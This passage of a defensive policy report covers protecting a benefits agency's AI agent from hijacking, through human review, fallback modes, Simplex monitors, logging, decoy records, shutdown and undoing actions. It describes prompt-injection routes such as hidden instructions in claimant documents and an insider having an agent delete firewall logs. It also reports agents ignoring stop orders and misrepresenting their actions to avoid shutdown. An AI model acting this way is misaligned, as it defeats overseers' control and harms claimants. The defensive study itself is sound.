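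Putting an officer at an automated gate adds less protection than it seems to. The officer and the software look at the same two images, and Mueller and colleagues note that people and software tend to find the same pairs difficult. In earlier experiments with software that was over 90% accurate, most people did better with its help than on their own, but worse than the software alone. They missed its errors and overturned many of its correct decisions.

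### Where a morph check belongs

Ngan and Grother advise stopping morphs before they reach a passport. The safest way is for a trained official to take the photograph in person and send it straight to the passport office, so the applicant never handles the file. Photo booths that transmit pictures directly are less secure, because someone could hold a tablet showing a morph up to the camera.

An agency that lets applicants supply their own photographs can run morph-detection software on each one. Detectors that examine a single image look for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or smudges around the iris. They can work well on morphs from the tools used to make their training images, but they often do very poorly on morphs from other tools. An attacker can also remove the traces by retouching the picture, or by printing and scanning it.

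Differential detectors compare the suspect photograph with one the agency knows is genuine, such as a live picture from a border gate. Their accuracy varies less from one morphing tool to another. *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (Biometric Update, May 2026) reported that one leading differential detector catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photograph in a hundred. Ngan suggested running such detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards. That would help an agency learn how common morphs are, but the traveller would already have crossed the border.

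When a detector flags a traveller at the border, the guidance recommends a separate inspection with a new, high-quality photograph. Officers can look for a scar or mole that appears in only one picture, or compare the shape of the ears. If the passport also stores fingerprints, they can check those. Officials often collect fingerprints in person, so an attacker is less likely to have altered them.

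An officer whose screen shows only the word "match" can miss a sign of a morph, a photo that blends two people's faces. Matching software calculates a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. Two pictures of one person usually score high and pictures of two strangers score low, so a score in between can indicate a morph, though it can also result from ageing or a poor photograph.

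Mueller and colleagues gave 54 Londoners the software's similarity score for each pair of faces, and gave another 56 only its verdict of match or mismatch. Both groups became more accurate by about the same amount. However, those who saw only the verdict leaned more towards answering "match", so they made more errors on pairs that showed two different people. They also became too confident about the pairs on which the software was least certain. Showing the score is an easy improvement, but it works only if the attacker can't control the score. An attacker who has hijacked a language model can make it report that it is "98% confident".

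### Why people miss rare attacks

Only 10% of the pairs in that experiment were mismatches, because impostors are rare in real life. People miss a target more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, note that it affects baggage screening as well as fingerprint examination. The effect differs from approval fatigue, which builds up with the number of requests, because it depends on how rarely anything is wrong.

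In one face-matching study that Mueller and colleagues cite, people missed 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. The effect also appears in professionals. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* mentions two studies that found no significant difference in performance, but several studies found that people become more willing to answer "match" when mismatches are rare. That is sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, because "match" is then nearly always correct, but it is dangerous for a border agency, because a missed impostor matters far more than a traveller delayed for five minutes.

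Real attacks are much rarer than one in ten. *You shall not pass*, another study of fake identity documents, estimates that under 1% of passengers present a fake. It concludes that laboratory results probably understate the errors at real checkpoints.

When attacks are rare, most of the cases a reviewer flags can be false alarms, even if the reviewer's attention never slips. Suppose one case in 1,000 is under attack, and a caseworker catches 80% of attacked cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 1,000 cases, the caseworker catches 0.8 attacked cases on average and raises about 20 false alarms (999 × 0.02). The table applies these illustrative rates to the benefits agency's 10,000 weekly cases.

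| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not attacked | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 208 | 9,792 | 10,000 |

Only about one flag in 26 is a real attack, so whoever investigates the flags may well start to dismiss them. If the low-prevalence effect also raised the caseworker's miss rate from 20% to 50%, the agency would catch five attacks a week instead of eight.

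The leading morph detector has the same problem. If one passport photograph in 1,000 were a morph, the detector would raise about 14 false alarms for each morph it caught. Ngan and Grother therefore advise an agency that expects few morphs to set the detector's threshold so that staff can investigate every flag. Where the risk is higher, they suggest a more sensitive setting and more investigators.

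A second check helps much more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another reviewer with the same error rates examined only the 208 flagged cases, using different evidence, they would confirm on average 6.4 of the eight attacks and only four of the 200 false alarms, so most of the remaining flags would be real. The second reviewer's job is also easier because about 4% of the flagged cases are attacks, nearly forty times the share in the whole caseload. Adding known bad cases to the queue raises that share further.

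As with two approvers, a second reviewer helps much less if both rely on the same misleading screen. A second reviewer who only confirms the first reviewer's flags also can't catch the two attacks that the first missed.

### What makes a human check independent

A human check is independent of the attacked system if a successful attack on the system does not also mislead the person. This depends mostly on where the person's evidence comes from. An official therefore cannot check an agent's recommendation against the agent's summary of a payslip. The original payslip can reveal a false figure in the summary, but not that the payslip itself is forged. The tax authority's payroll records can reveal both problems because they come from neither the agent nor the claimant. A live photograph that an official takes has the same advantage over a picture that the applicant supplies.

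Green regards asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer as a promising way to improve their judgment. The caseworker could enter the monthly income from the payslip before the screen shows the agent's figure. Ordinary software could then compare the two and hold the case if they differed. At one minute per case, this would take about 167 hours a week across the whole caseload, so the agency might reserve it for large awards and for claims where the agent's figure changes the outcome.

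Judging a case before seeing the software's answer protects reviewers only partly. Mueller and colleagues had participants judge every pair before they saw the software's answer. Among those who then saw only its verdict, even the first judgments soon shifted towards "match", apparently because these participants had learned what the answer usually was. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes designs that deliberately introduce friction so that operators think critically about the system's advice. Such designs may keep reviewers attentive, but reviewers also need something to compare the output with.

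The reviewer also needs time to look at the evidence and permission to act on it. If the agency expects 60 decisions an hour, a caseworker won't open the payroll records, however easy they are to reach. If an override requires a written justification and an approval doesn't, approving is easier. Requiring a short reason for both would remove that difference. The agency should also tell caseworkers which of their decisions later proved wrong, so they can learn which outputs to distrust.

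Officials have no independent evidence against which to check some outputs when they have to decide. Nobody can look up whether a claimant will commit fraud next year, so a caseworker can't tell whether a risk score has been manipulated. The agency should assume that human review won't protect against manipulated scores of this kind, and should never let the score alone stop a payment or exempt a claim from checks.

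## Falling back to a safer mode or to manual work

When an agency can no longer trust an AI system's output, and its staff can't check every case, it needs another way to do the work. It may also need one when a model becomes unavailable for reasons other than an attack. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. An agency whose service depended on one of them would have needed a fallback for nearly three weeks.

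### Trigger, switch, safer mode and return

A trigger can start a fallback for a single case or for the whole service. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) gives a single-case example, an agent that diagnoses faults in a safety-critical setting. If data are missing or the evidence conflicts, a supervising component halts the agent, which takes no physical action, and passes the case to a person with a short explanation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend the same default for agents in general. The benefits agency might trigger a fallback for the whole service after ten forbidden tool calls in an hour.

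The switch then moves the work from the agent to whatever replaces it. It has to work even if an attacker controls the model, so ordinary software should revoke the agent's credentials and send new cases elsewhere. It also has to handle half-finished cases, because otherwise the agent and a caseworker may both decide the same claim. The software can lock each half-finished case until a caseworker takes it over.

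After the switch, the agency works in a safer mode until it meets its conditions for returning to normal operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on software that overrides unsafe controllers, distinguishes two kinds of fallback. An unlatched fallback ends as soon as the danger signal clears, while a latched one continues until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval. An agency under attack should use a latched fallback, because an attacker can stop for an hour and then start again.

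The threshold for returning to full service can also be stricter than the threshold for leaving it. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), a neural network balanced a pendulum upright, with a simpler controller in reserve. The researchers measured the pendulum's instability on a scale where 0 is perfect balance and 1 is the estimated limit of what the simpler controller could recover from. The simpler controller took over at 1, and the network regained control only once instability fell below 0.1. Without this gap, control could pass back and forth many times a second. The benefits agency could leave full service after ten forbidden calls in an hour, but return only when staff have found the cause and the agent has made no such calls in a week of testing.

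### Five levels for the benefits agent

An agency rarely has to choose between full automation and none. The table shows five levels of service for the benefits agent.

| Level | What continues (illustrative) | When the agency would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Full service | The agent reads documents, drafts decisions and takes the actions its permissions and approval gates allow | Normal operation |
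| Drafting only | The agent reads and drafts, but staff make every change and send every letter | The agent attempts forbidden actions, but its drafts match the documents |
| Rules-based system | Ordinary software calculates simple awards from an online form and payroll records, and caseworkers take other claims | The drafts are wrong, or the model is unavailable |
| Caseworkers alone | Staff read the documents and decide the most urgent claims | The rules-based system is also suspect |
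| Suspension | The agency decides no claims but continues existing payments | Staff can't trust the case records either |

The agency doesn't have to go through the levels in order. If hidden instructions are corrupting the drafts, it should go straight to the rules-based system, where no language model reads anything a claimant sends. It can still restore service in stages, starting with drafting only.

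Levels that do more harm should require stronger evidence to trigger. Removing the agent's access to bank accounts leaves staff with about 200 changes a week to make, so software can remove it automatically on a weak suspicion. Suspension leaves 10,000 new cases a week undecided, so a senior official should order it.

False alarms matter at every level, because staff may disable a fallback that keeps interrupting them. Hobbs and colleagues describe this problem in a system that stops fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The system's designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

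### What counts as safe depends on the service

A car can usually stop somewhere safe, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues note that its safe state may instead be to fly in circles. A benefits service is more like the aircraft, because claimants still need to be paid. If the agency stopped all payments whenever it stopped the AI agent, every claimant would lose their payments, even if the attacker had stopped only a few.

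Ordinary payment software should repeat each claimant's last correct payment to the account on file before the attack began. The agency will overpay some people whose income has risen, but it can correct an overpayment later, whereas a family evicted after a missed payment may not be able to get its home back. New claimants have no earlier payment to repeat, so the agency could pay them a provisional amount once a caseworker has confirmed their identity.

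Other services have different safe states. An office that licenses explosives can hold all applications, because nothing dangerous happens while they wait. An emergency call centre that loses its AI triage should treat every call as urgent until a person has listened to it, because calls can't be put on hold. Military systems, like benefit payments, can't always wait until an attack is over. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends that the Air Force research ways to keep systems working while under attack, including direct human intervention.

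### Passing uncertain cases to people

Under abstention, a model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a person, so the fallback operates case by case. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) measures such a system by two quantities:

coverage = cases the model decides ÷ all cases

selective risk = cases the model decides wrongly ÷ cases the model decides

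Suppose the benefits agent decides all 10,000 weekly cases and gets 300 wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 3%. If it instead passes the 2,000 least certain cases to caseworkers and makes 80 errors in the other 8,000, its coverage falls to 80% and its selective risk to 1%. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains that designers usually set a confidence threshold below which the model abstains. They also set a minimum coverage, since a model that abstains too often saves little work.

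Sending low-confidence cases to caseworkers catches ordinary errors because a model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. An attacker can get around this. Nesti and colleagues point out that tiny changes to an input can make a neural network give a wrong answer with very high confidence. If ten of the agency's cases contain such an attack, they will be among the 8,000 that the agent decides. A stricter threshold that sent 4,000 cases to caseworkers would double their work and still leave all ten with the agent.

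An attack can reverse the connection between confidence and correctness. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, altered images so that classifiers became more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The classifiers still got as many images right as before, so an agency that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack. It worked on three popular ways of estimating uncertainty and on a network designed to abstain when uncertain. The experiments used image classifiers, but a hijacked language model's stated confidence is no more reliable.

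The agency should therefore also pass cases to people for reasons that don't depend on the model's confidence. Software can hold any claim in which the payslip disagrees with the payroll records. The agency can also send caseworkers a random sample of the cases the model is confident about, since an attacker can't control which cases are picked. A 2% sample would include on average only one of 50 attacked cases, so it is better for discovering a widespread attack than for stopping a particular theft.

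### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, a fallback design from control engineering, has three parts: an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control between them. The design doesn't depend on the main system's confidence or even on detecting an attack. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

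The monitor has to switch before the system reaches the danger, while the simple controller can still prevent it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the system safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but braking can no longer save it. A car moving at speed v with maximum braking a needs a distance of

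v² ÷ 2a

to stop. At 100 miles an hour (44.7 metres a second), with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres. The monitor must apply the brakes before the wall is that close, with a margin for its own reaction time.

The aircraft system that Hobbs and colleagues describe works this way, although its advanced controller is a human pilot. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted an imminent crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It didn't need information about why the aircraft was heading for the ground, so a monitor of this kind would respond in the same way to an unconscious pilot, a software fault or a hijacked AI system.

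Engineers have also used Simplex to defend against attackers. *S3A* (2012) put the simple controller and the monitor on a separate chip, so that malware in the advanced controller couldn't reach them. Nesti and colleagues tested a small rover that a neural network drove down a corridor. The monitor limited the rover's speed near walls and stopped it if it got too close. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's top speed, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and it finished the course without needing a stop. They concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack. An attacker trying to cause a crash would have been a harder test.

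The rover's monitor used only laser distance measurements. Only the untrusted side had the camera and the internet connection. An agency needs a similar separation, so its monitor should read the payment ledger rather than the agent's account of what it has paid.

### Which government systems have a clear boundary

Simplex works only when software can measure the danger, engineers can calculate a safe boundary, and a simple controller can keep the system inside it. Some government systems meet all three conditions. Traffic signals must never show green in two conflicting directions, and they can fall back to fixed timings. A waterworks can use a basic controller to keep chlorine within set limits. A drone can have a minimum altitude and areas it must not enter.

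The benefits agency has such a boundary for money. Suppose it will risk at most $20,000 a day on payments to newly changed accounts, and up to five payments of $1,000 may already be on their way when it switches. The monitor then has to switch at $15,000, because the last $5,000 may be impossible to recall. Like a cap, this switch doesn't catch a thief who stays below the limit.

Wrongful refusals of benefits or asylum have no comparable boundary. Software can count refusals, but no measurement shows in advance that a particular refusal will be unjust. A sudden rise in refusals can trigger a fallback, but by then some people will have received wrong decisions.

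Language model researchers are similarly cautious. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt ideas such as Simplex to agents that fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware as an open question. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models that advise industrial plants, the model proposes an action and an independent evaluator decides whether it is admissible. The framework borrows this separation from Simplex but disclaims the formal safety guarantees. The benefits agency should do the same, and call only the payment limit "verified".

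### How quickly a backlog grows

A manual fallback can be perfectly safe and still fail because there are too few people. Suppose the agency stops the agent for two weeks, and caseworkers can decide 2,000 of the 10,000 cases that arrive each week. The backlog is then

(10,000 − 2,000) × 2 = 16,000 cases

When the agent returns, it has to handle new cases as well as old ones. If it can process 12,000 a week and the caseworkers continue their manual work, the agency clears the backlog in

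16,000 ÷ (12,000 + 2,000 − 10,000) = 4 weeks

A two-week stoppage therefore disrupts the service for six weeks. If the caseworkers return to other duties as soon as the agent is back, clearing the backlog takes eight weeks instead of four. If the agent can then handle only the usual 10,000, the backlog never clears. A stoppage of 19 days, the length of time Anthropic's models were withdrawn, would leave a backlog of almost 22,000 cases. All these figures are illustrative except the 19 days.

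If the rules-based system could decide 5,000 simple claims a week, the backlog after two weeks would be 6,000 instead of 16,000, and the agency would clear it in a week and a half. To get the same result without it, the agency would need three and a half times as many caseworkers on manual work.

The agency also has to choose which 2,000 cases come first. People with no other income should have priority, and the agency needs a way to identify them without the agent, such as a question on the claim form. A growing backlog pressures managers to restore the agent before anyone has found the cause of the attack, so they should set the conditions for its return in advance.

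### Britain's passport gates, May 2024

Britain had to switch to manual passport checks nationwide on the evening of 7 May 2024, when a technical fault in the Home Office's network disabled its face-recognition e-gates. The government found no sign of an attack. *Government told e-gates no longer reliable after latest meltdown causes passenger chaos* (Gregory, 2024) reports that the country had 270 gates at 15 air and rail ports, and that engineers detected the fault at 7.44 pm.

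According to Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament, the response began within six minutes and the manual procedure within an hour. Border officers checked passports by hand, and the Border Force brought in staff who didn't normally work at the control desks. The gates began to recover around half past midnight. Many passengers had waited two or three hours. The minister responsible, Tom Pursglove, told MPs that officers had carried out all the proper checks and that the contingency plan had worked.

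The long queues were to be expected, because more than 90 million of about 132 million yearly arrivals used the gates. If the proportions were typical that evening, officers had to handle about three times their usual number of travellers. The Border Force kept its security checks and accepted the delay, which is the right choice at a border.

The evening was a fairly easy test, however. The fault lasted less than five hours, and one MP pointed out that much busier days would come later in the year. In Glasgow, the gates recovered just before 12 flights landed. A cyberattack might last for days, and the Border Force can't borrow officers for that long without neglecting their other duties.

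The fallback may also have relied on some of the equipment that failed. An MP told the Commons that Belfast International Airport, which has no e-gates, had reported problems with Border Force systems. Computer Weekly reported that the fault affected some policing, passport and immigration systems, although Pursglove said police access was unaffected. If officers at the desks need the same network as the gates, an attack on that network could disable both. An agency should therefore list everything its manual procedure depends on, including databases, the login system and telephones.

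Outsiders can't check how well the fallback worked. Parallel Parliament's *Immigration Controls* (2024) records that when an MP asked for the investigation to be published, the government replied that it doesn't comment on operational issues at the border. That may deny attackers useful information, but it also prevents other agencies from learning from the failure.

### Losing the skill to work without AI

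When Britain's passport gates failed, border officers were still in practice at checking passports by hand because they did it every day. Caseworkers who have spent two years approving an AI agent's drafts may be out of practice at doing the work themselves.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only about three months on either side of the change. It was not a randomised experiment, so differences in patients or workload may explain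 part of the fall.

The six-point fall can't be applied directly to benefits offices, because reading a payslip is a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen, but it is a reason not to assume that experienced staff will perform as well as they did before the AI arrived. New staff may never have learned the work at all. To keep staff in practice, the agency could have each caseworker decide a few ordinary claims every week from start to finish without the agent. This would also show how many cases the staff can handle, which the agency can confirm in fallback drills. If that number has fallen from 2,000 a week to 1,000, the backlog after two weeks is 18,000, and clearing it takes six weeks instead of four.

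### Attackers who trigger the fallback on purpose

Attackers may try to trigger a fallback on purpose. Someone who wants to disrupt the benefits agency could send it hundreds of documents with obvious hidden instructions, hoping the agency will shut down the agent. A fraudster might want the fallback so that a claim goes to a hurried caseworker who won't compare the payslip with the payroll records.

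Attackers can abuse abstention in the same way. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes how an attacker with no medical knowledge could alter a patient's data to make a diagnostic model uncertain. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that altering a prompt, or adding certain strings of text to it, could lower a language model's stated confidence in its answer. Most of the countermeasures it tested were ineffective or made things worse.

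*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on systems that learn which model or human expert should handle each case. The attacks sent cases to a less suitable decision-maker, or to one the attacker chose. A corrupt specialist who is paid per case could profit by directing cases to themselves. The paper also proposes a training method and reports that it makes the choice of decision-maker much more robust. The method's guarantees cover only small changes to an input, but a claimant can submit an entirely different document.

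The agency's best defence is to keep each fallback as narrow as possible. A suspicious document should move only that claim to manual handling, and a hundred suspicious documents from one source should go to a separate queue. If each took a caseworker 15 minutes, 500 such documents in the ordinary queue would take 125 hours away from other claimants. Limiting how many documents each claimant can submit makes it harder to flood the queue, although an attacker with many stolen identities can get around the limit.

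The manual route also has to keep the checks that protect money. Even when there is a backlog, a caseworker should still check the claimant's income against payroll records and phone the claimant before changing a bank account. Dropping these checks to save time would give fraudsters a reason to trigger the fallback, which otherwise gains them little except delay. The agency can also assign manual cases to caseworkers at random, so an attacker can't choose a careless or corrupt one.

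With these defences, the objection applies much less to thieves than to saboteurs. A hostile state that wants payments to fail before an election would be satisfied with delay. Continuing existing payments limits what it can achieve, because even a full suspension doesn't stop the money that most claimants are waiting for. New claimants would still wait, and how long depends mainly on how many cases the agency can decide without the agent.

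## Detecting an attack, stopping the system and reversing the damage

A fallback starts only after a person or software detects the attack. Until then, the benefits agent keeps producing corrupted decisions, and staff later have to find and correct each one. How well they can do that depends on what the agency was already logging when the attack began.

Researchers have paid little attention to this stage. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) draws on 98 sources to catalogue 452 safeguards against attacks on AI agents. Only 14 repair what an attack has corrupted, such as an agent's memory, and only two support the response after an incident, for example by revoking access or notifying the people affected.

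### What to log

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean the model's full input and output as well as every tool call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add the agent's use of memory and any change to its identity or privileges. The benefits agency's log might contain the following:

| Entry | What investigators can find out from it |
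|---|---|
| The full prompt, including documents | Which document carried the hidden instruction |
| The model's full output | What the model attempted, including actions that software blocked |
| Every tool call, with the old and new values | Which records the agent read or changed, and what they contained before |
| The credential used, and the person who started the task | Whether the agent, a caseworker or someone with a stolen key was responsible |
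| The versions of the model, its instructions and its memory | Which other cases the same compromised version handled |

An incomplete log limits the damage that staff can reverse. If the log records that the agent changed a claimant's bank account number but doesn't record the old number, staff can see the damage but can't undo it without asking the claimant.

Full logs also create a risk, because they contain payslips and addresses that a thief would want, so the agency has to restrict access to the logs. They grow quickly and much of the material is repetitive, so the agency can save space by storing each document once and having later entries refer to it.

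The agent must not be able to alter the log. The Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. At the benefits agency, the records and payment systems should write the log entries themselves, to storage that the agent can't reach. Investigators can then compare the agent's account of its work with what those systems recorded.

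### Why a hijacked agent looks normal

Software that has learned an agent's normal behaviour has little to flag when the agent is hijacked. When a thief logs in with a stolen password, the log may show an unfamiliar device or country, but a hijacked agent uses its own credentials, from its own server, at its usual hours, and makes the same types of call it makes all day. That is why the fraud in the procurement scenario set off no alert.

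The evidence is more often in connections between entries. A change of bank account is ordinary, but it is suspicious if the caseworker had asked the agent only for a summary, or if the new account number appears on nine other claims. The agency's monitoring software therefore has to compare what the agent did with what someone asked it to do, and compare cases with one another.

Failed tool calls can give an earlier warning. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, and their failures may leave traces. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker fails 199 times on average before the first success. If one failure in twenty produces a tool call that the software refuses, the agency receives about ten warnings before an attack succeeds. An attacker who has practised elsewhere on the same model will trigger fewer warnings, and an attack that needs only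 permitted calls may trigger none.

### Decoy records

The agency can also plant decoy records, which security staff call honeytokens. A decoy looks like a real claim but belongs to nobody, so no legitimate task should open it. If the agent tries to open one, the agency has strong evidence of an attack or a serious fault, even if the records system refuses the attempt. The agency has to exclude decoys from payments and statistics, and set the alarm to ignore routine backups.

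Suppose the agency has 500,000 records, of which 500 are decoys. An attacker who copies 1,000 records at random has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of hitting at least one decoy, and one who copies 3,000 has a 95% chance. Decoys are therefore good at exposing bulk theft, but a spy who wants one official's address will almost certainly miss them. The agency could give some decoys the names of people a spy might look up, so that a search by name also returns the decoy. It would then get an occasional false alarm when a caseworker legitimately searches for that person.

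A decoy can also be a password or access key that opens nothing, left where only an intruder would look. These decoys don't help against an attack that stays within the open claim, such as a hidden instruction to misreport the claimant's income.

### Cutting off the agent

Software can respond to weak evidence without stopping the whole service. The Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes several degrees of interruption, including pausing the agent, narrowing its permissions, passing a decision to a person and rolling back its work. At the benefits agency, the agent might lose access to a claim after three refused calls on it. If it tries to open a decoy, it should immediately lose access to all records,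 because there is hardly any innocent reason to do so.

Disabling an AI agent's login account may not stop the agent. Many systems issue a temporary token at login and accept it until it expires. If the payment system checks only the expiry time, an agent with a one-hour token can keep altering accounts for up to an hour. The agent may also have separate keys for email and document storage, and it may have started helper agents with their own credentials.

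The Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted register of agents and keys. Every system denies access to any agent or key that isn't on the register, and staff regularly compare the register with the agents that are running. Removing an agent from the register cuts it off everywhere, provided each system checks the register at every request.

A full stop at the benefits agency might go as follows:

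1. The records, payment and mail systems reject every request from the agent and its helpers.
2. Software freezes actions that the agent has already queued, such as tonight's payments and letters waiting for the printer.
3. Staff copy the agent's memory, instructions and logs before anyone restarts it, since these may be the only evidence of how the attack worked.
4. The fallback takes over the open cases.

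None of these steps should need the agent's cooperation. The agent that deleted a safety researcher's messages ignored an order to stop, even though nobody had attacked it. The Directorate and its partners also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. The stop control should therefore not be a message to the agent or a program on its server, and the agent's credentials must not let it change the register.

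Someone also has to be available to order the system stopped. If an attack begins at 7 p.m. on Friday and the only person with that authority returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, the attacker has 62 hours before anyone can give the order.

### GoEX, an early design for undoing an agent's actions

Stopping the agent does not undo its past actions. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed software that would let people reverse them. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than a proposal for it. An agent could therefore act before a person reviewed the action, as long as the person could reverse it or knew that the possible damage was small.

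GoEX handles files, databases and calls to web services, and can undo a change in two ways. With reversal, the language model writes an opposite command, such as one that puts back a deleted row. GoEX can test the command and its opposite on a small mock database first. With versioning, the database holds the change open until the user confirms it or returns to the earlier state. Versioning guarantees that the earlier state is restored correctly, but other users may have to wait until the change is confirmed or undone. Reversal avoids that wait but depends on the model writing the right command.

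For web services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and the actions that reverse them. If an action isn't in the table, the model suggests a way to reverse it, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model "to be wrong at most once". One mistake may be acceptable for a chat message but not for a payment. An attacker who controls the model could also make it write an undo command that does nothing or causes more damage.

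GoEX lets developers fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions with a reliable opposite. A benefits agency should use only this option. When an action has no opposite, such as sending an email, GoEX instead limits which credentials the agent receives. Patil and colleagues published the design without measurements, but later systems have tested its main ideas.

### Staging changes before they take effect

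An AI agent's changes are easiest to reverse before they take effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes an agent's file changes in a private copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task is finished, the software checks all the changes together, including which earlier results each one came from, and then applies or discards them.

Checking the whole task can reveal a problem that isn't visible in any single step. In one test, an agent reads a setup note and runs a helper command that looks routine but adds a line to a file that controls remote logins. Checking the command alone does not reveal the problem. Cordon runs the command on the private copy, finds the change to the sensitive file and blocks it.

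Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 test tasks. Defences based on existing methods stopped 14, detected 5 only after the damage and missed 26. The comparison favours Cordon because its developers built the 45 tasks around the kinds of violation it checks for. With a person approving each risky step, tasks took about 23% longer than without Cordon. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent did as well with Cordon as without it.

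The benefits agency could hold the agent's changes until six each evening. Before releasing them, software would check for signs of an attack, such as one account number on several claims or an unusual number of refusals. This protects claimants only if the software detects the attack; otherwise, the corrupted changes take effect with the rest that evening.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

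Staging every action would make an agent slow and sometimes useless, because it may need a real answer from another system before it can continue. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether they can be undone. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, though the hotel may charge a fee. It holds the email until the whole task has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

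They tested Atomix on 500 runs in which something went wrong and the agent should not have sent its email:

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undoing actions afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Two older methods also sent no wrong emails, but they needed more code for each tool. Every method delivered all 500 emails that the agent should have sent, so Atomix did not prevent the wrong ones by blocking all emails.

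The last row matters most to an agency, because one wrong entry in a list of tools removed most of the protection. The benefits agency already has to classify actions for its approval gates, so it can use the same register here and have a second person check each entry. Atomix also does not judge whether an action is sensible, so it would release the email from a hijacked task that finishes without errors. The tests covered faults, timeouts and conflicts, but not attacks.

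### Compensating actions

When an action has affected another organisation's system, the agency can't restore that system to an earlier state. It can only take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the first, such as asking a bank to return a payment. The agency has to prepare compensating actions in advance. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that saves each step's inputs, outputs and context, so that it can work out how to reverse the step even if the original agent is no longer available.

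When one action depends on another, the order in which they are reversed matters. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) gives an algorithm that reads the completed actions from a log, works out which depended on which, and starts with those that no other action depends on. For each, it looks up the compensating action, fills in the details from the log and marks the original as compensated. Suppose the benefits agent reduced an award and then sent the new figure to the housing office, which cut the family's rent support. The algorithm would correct the housing office's figure before restoring the award. The one exception is that an agency under attack should first block any account that is about to receive another payment.

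The best-known measured result comes from STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR* (2026), STRATUS keeps a list of its actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a repair makes matters worse. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. Undo therefore seems to help agents recover from their own mistakes, but the benchmarks had no attacker, and a cloud server is much easier to restore than a family's rent payments.

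Some compensating actions have deadlines. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every service should return an "undo context" with its answer, stating how to reverse the action and for how long this is possible. A service might allow a cancellation for only a day, or cancel an order without refunding its cost. If the agency had this information for every action, staff could start with the reversals that had the closest deadlines.

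### Snapshots and what they leave out

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system at one moment. Restoring one is fast, but it also removes every legitimate change made since then. In the earlier example, an attack corrupts 150 of the 30,000 cases the agent handles over three weeks. Restoring the database to its state before the attack would also undo the 29,850 sound cases. Staff should instead use the log to restore individual records, and use the snapshot to look up old values that the log lacks.

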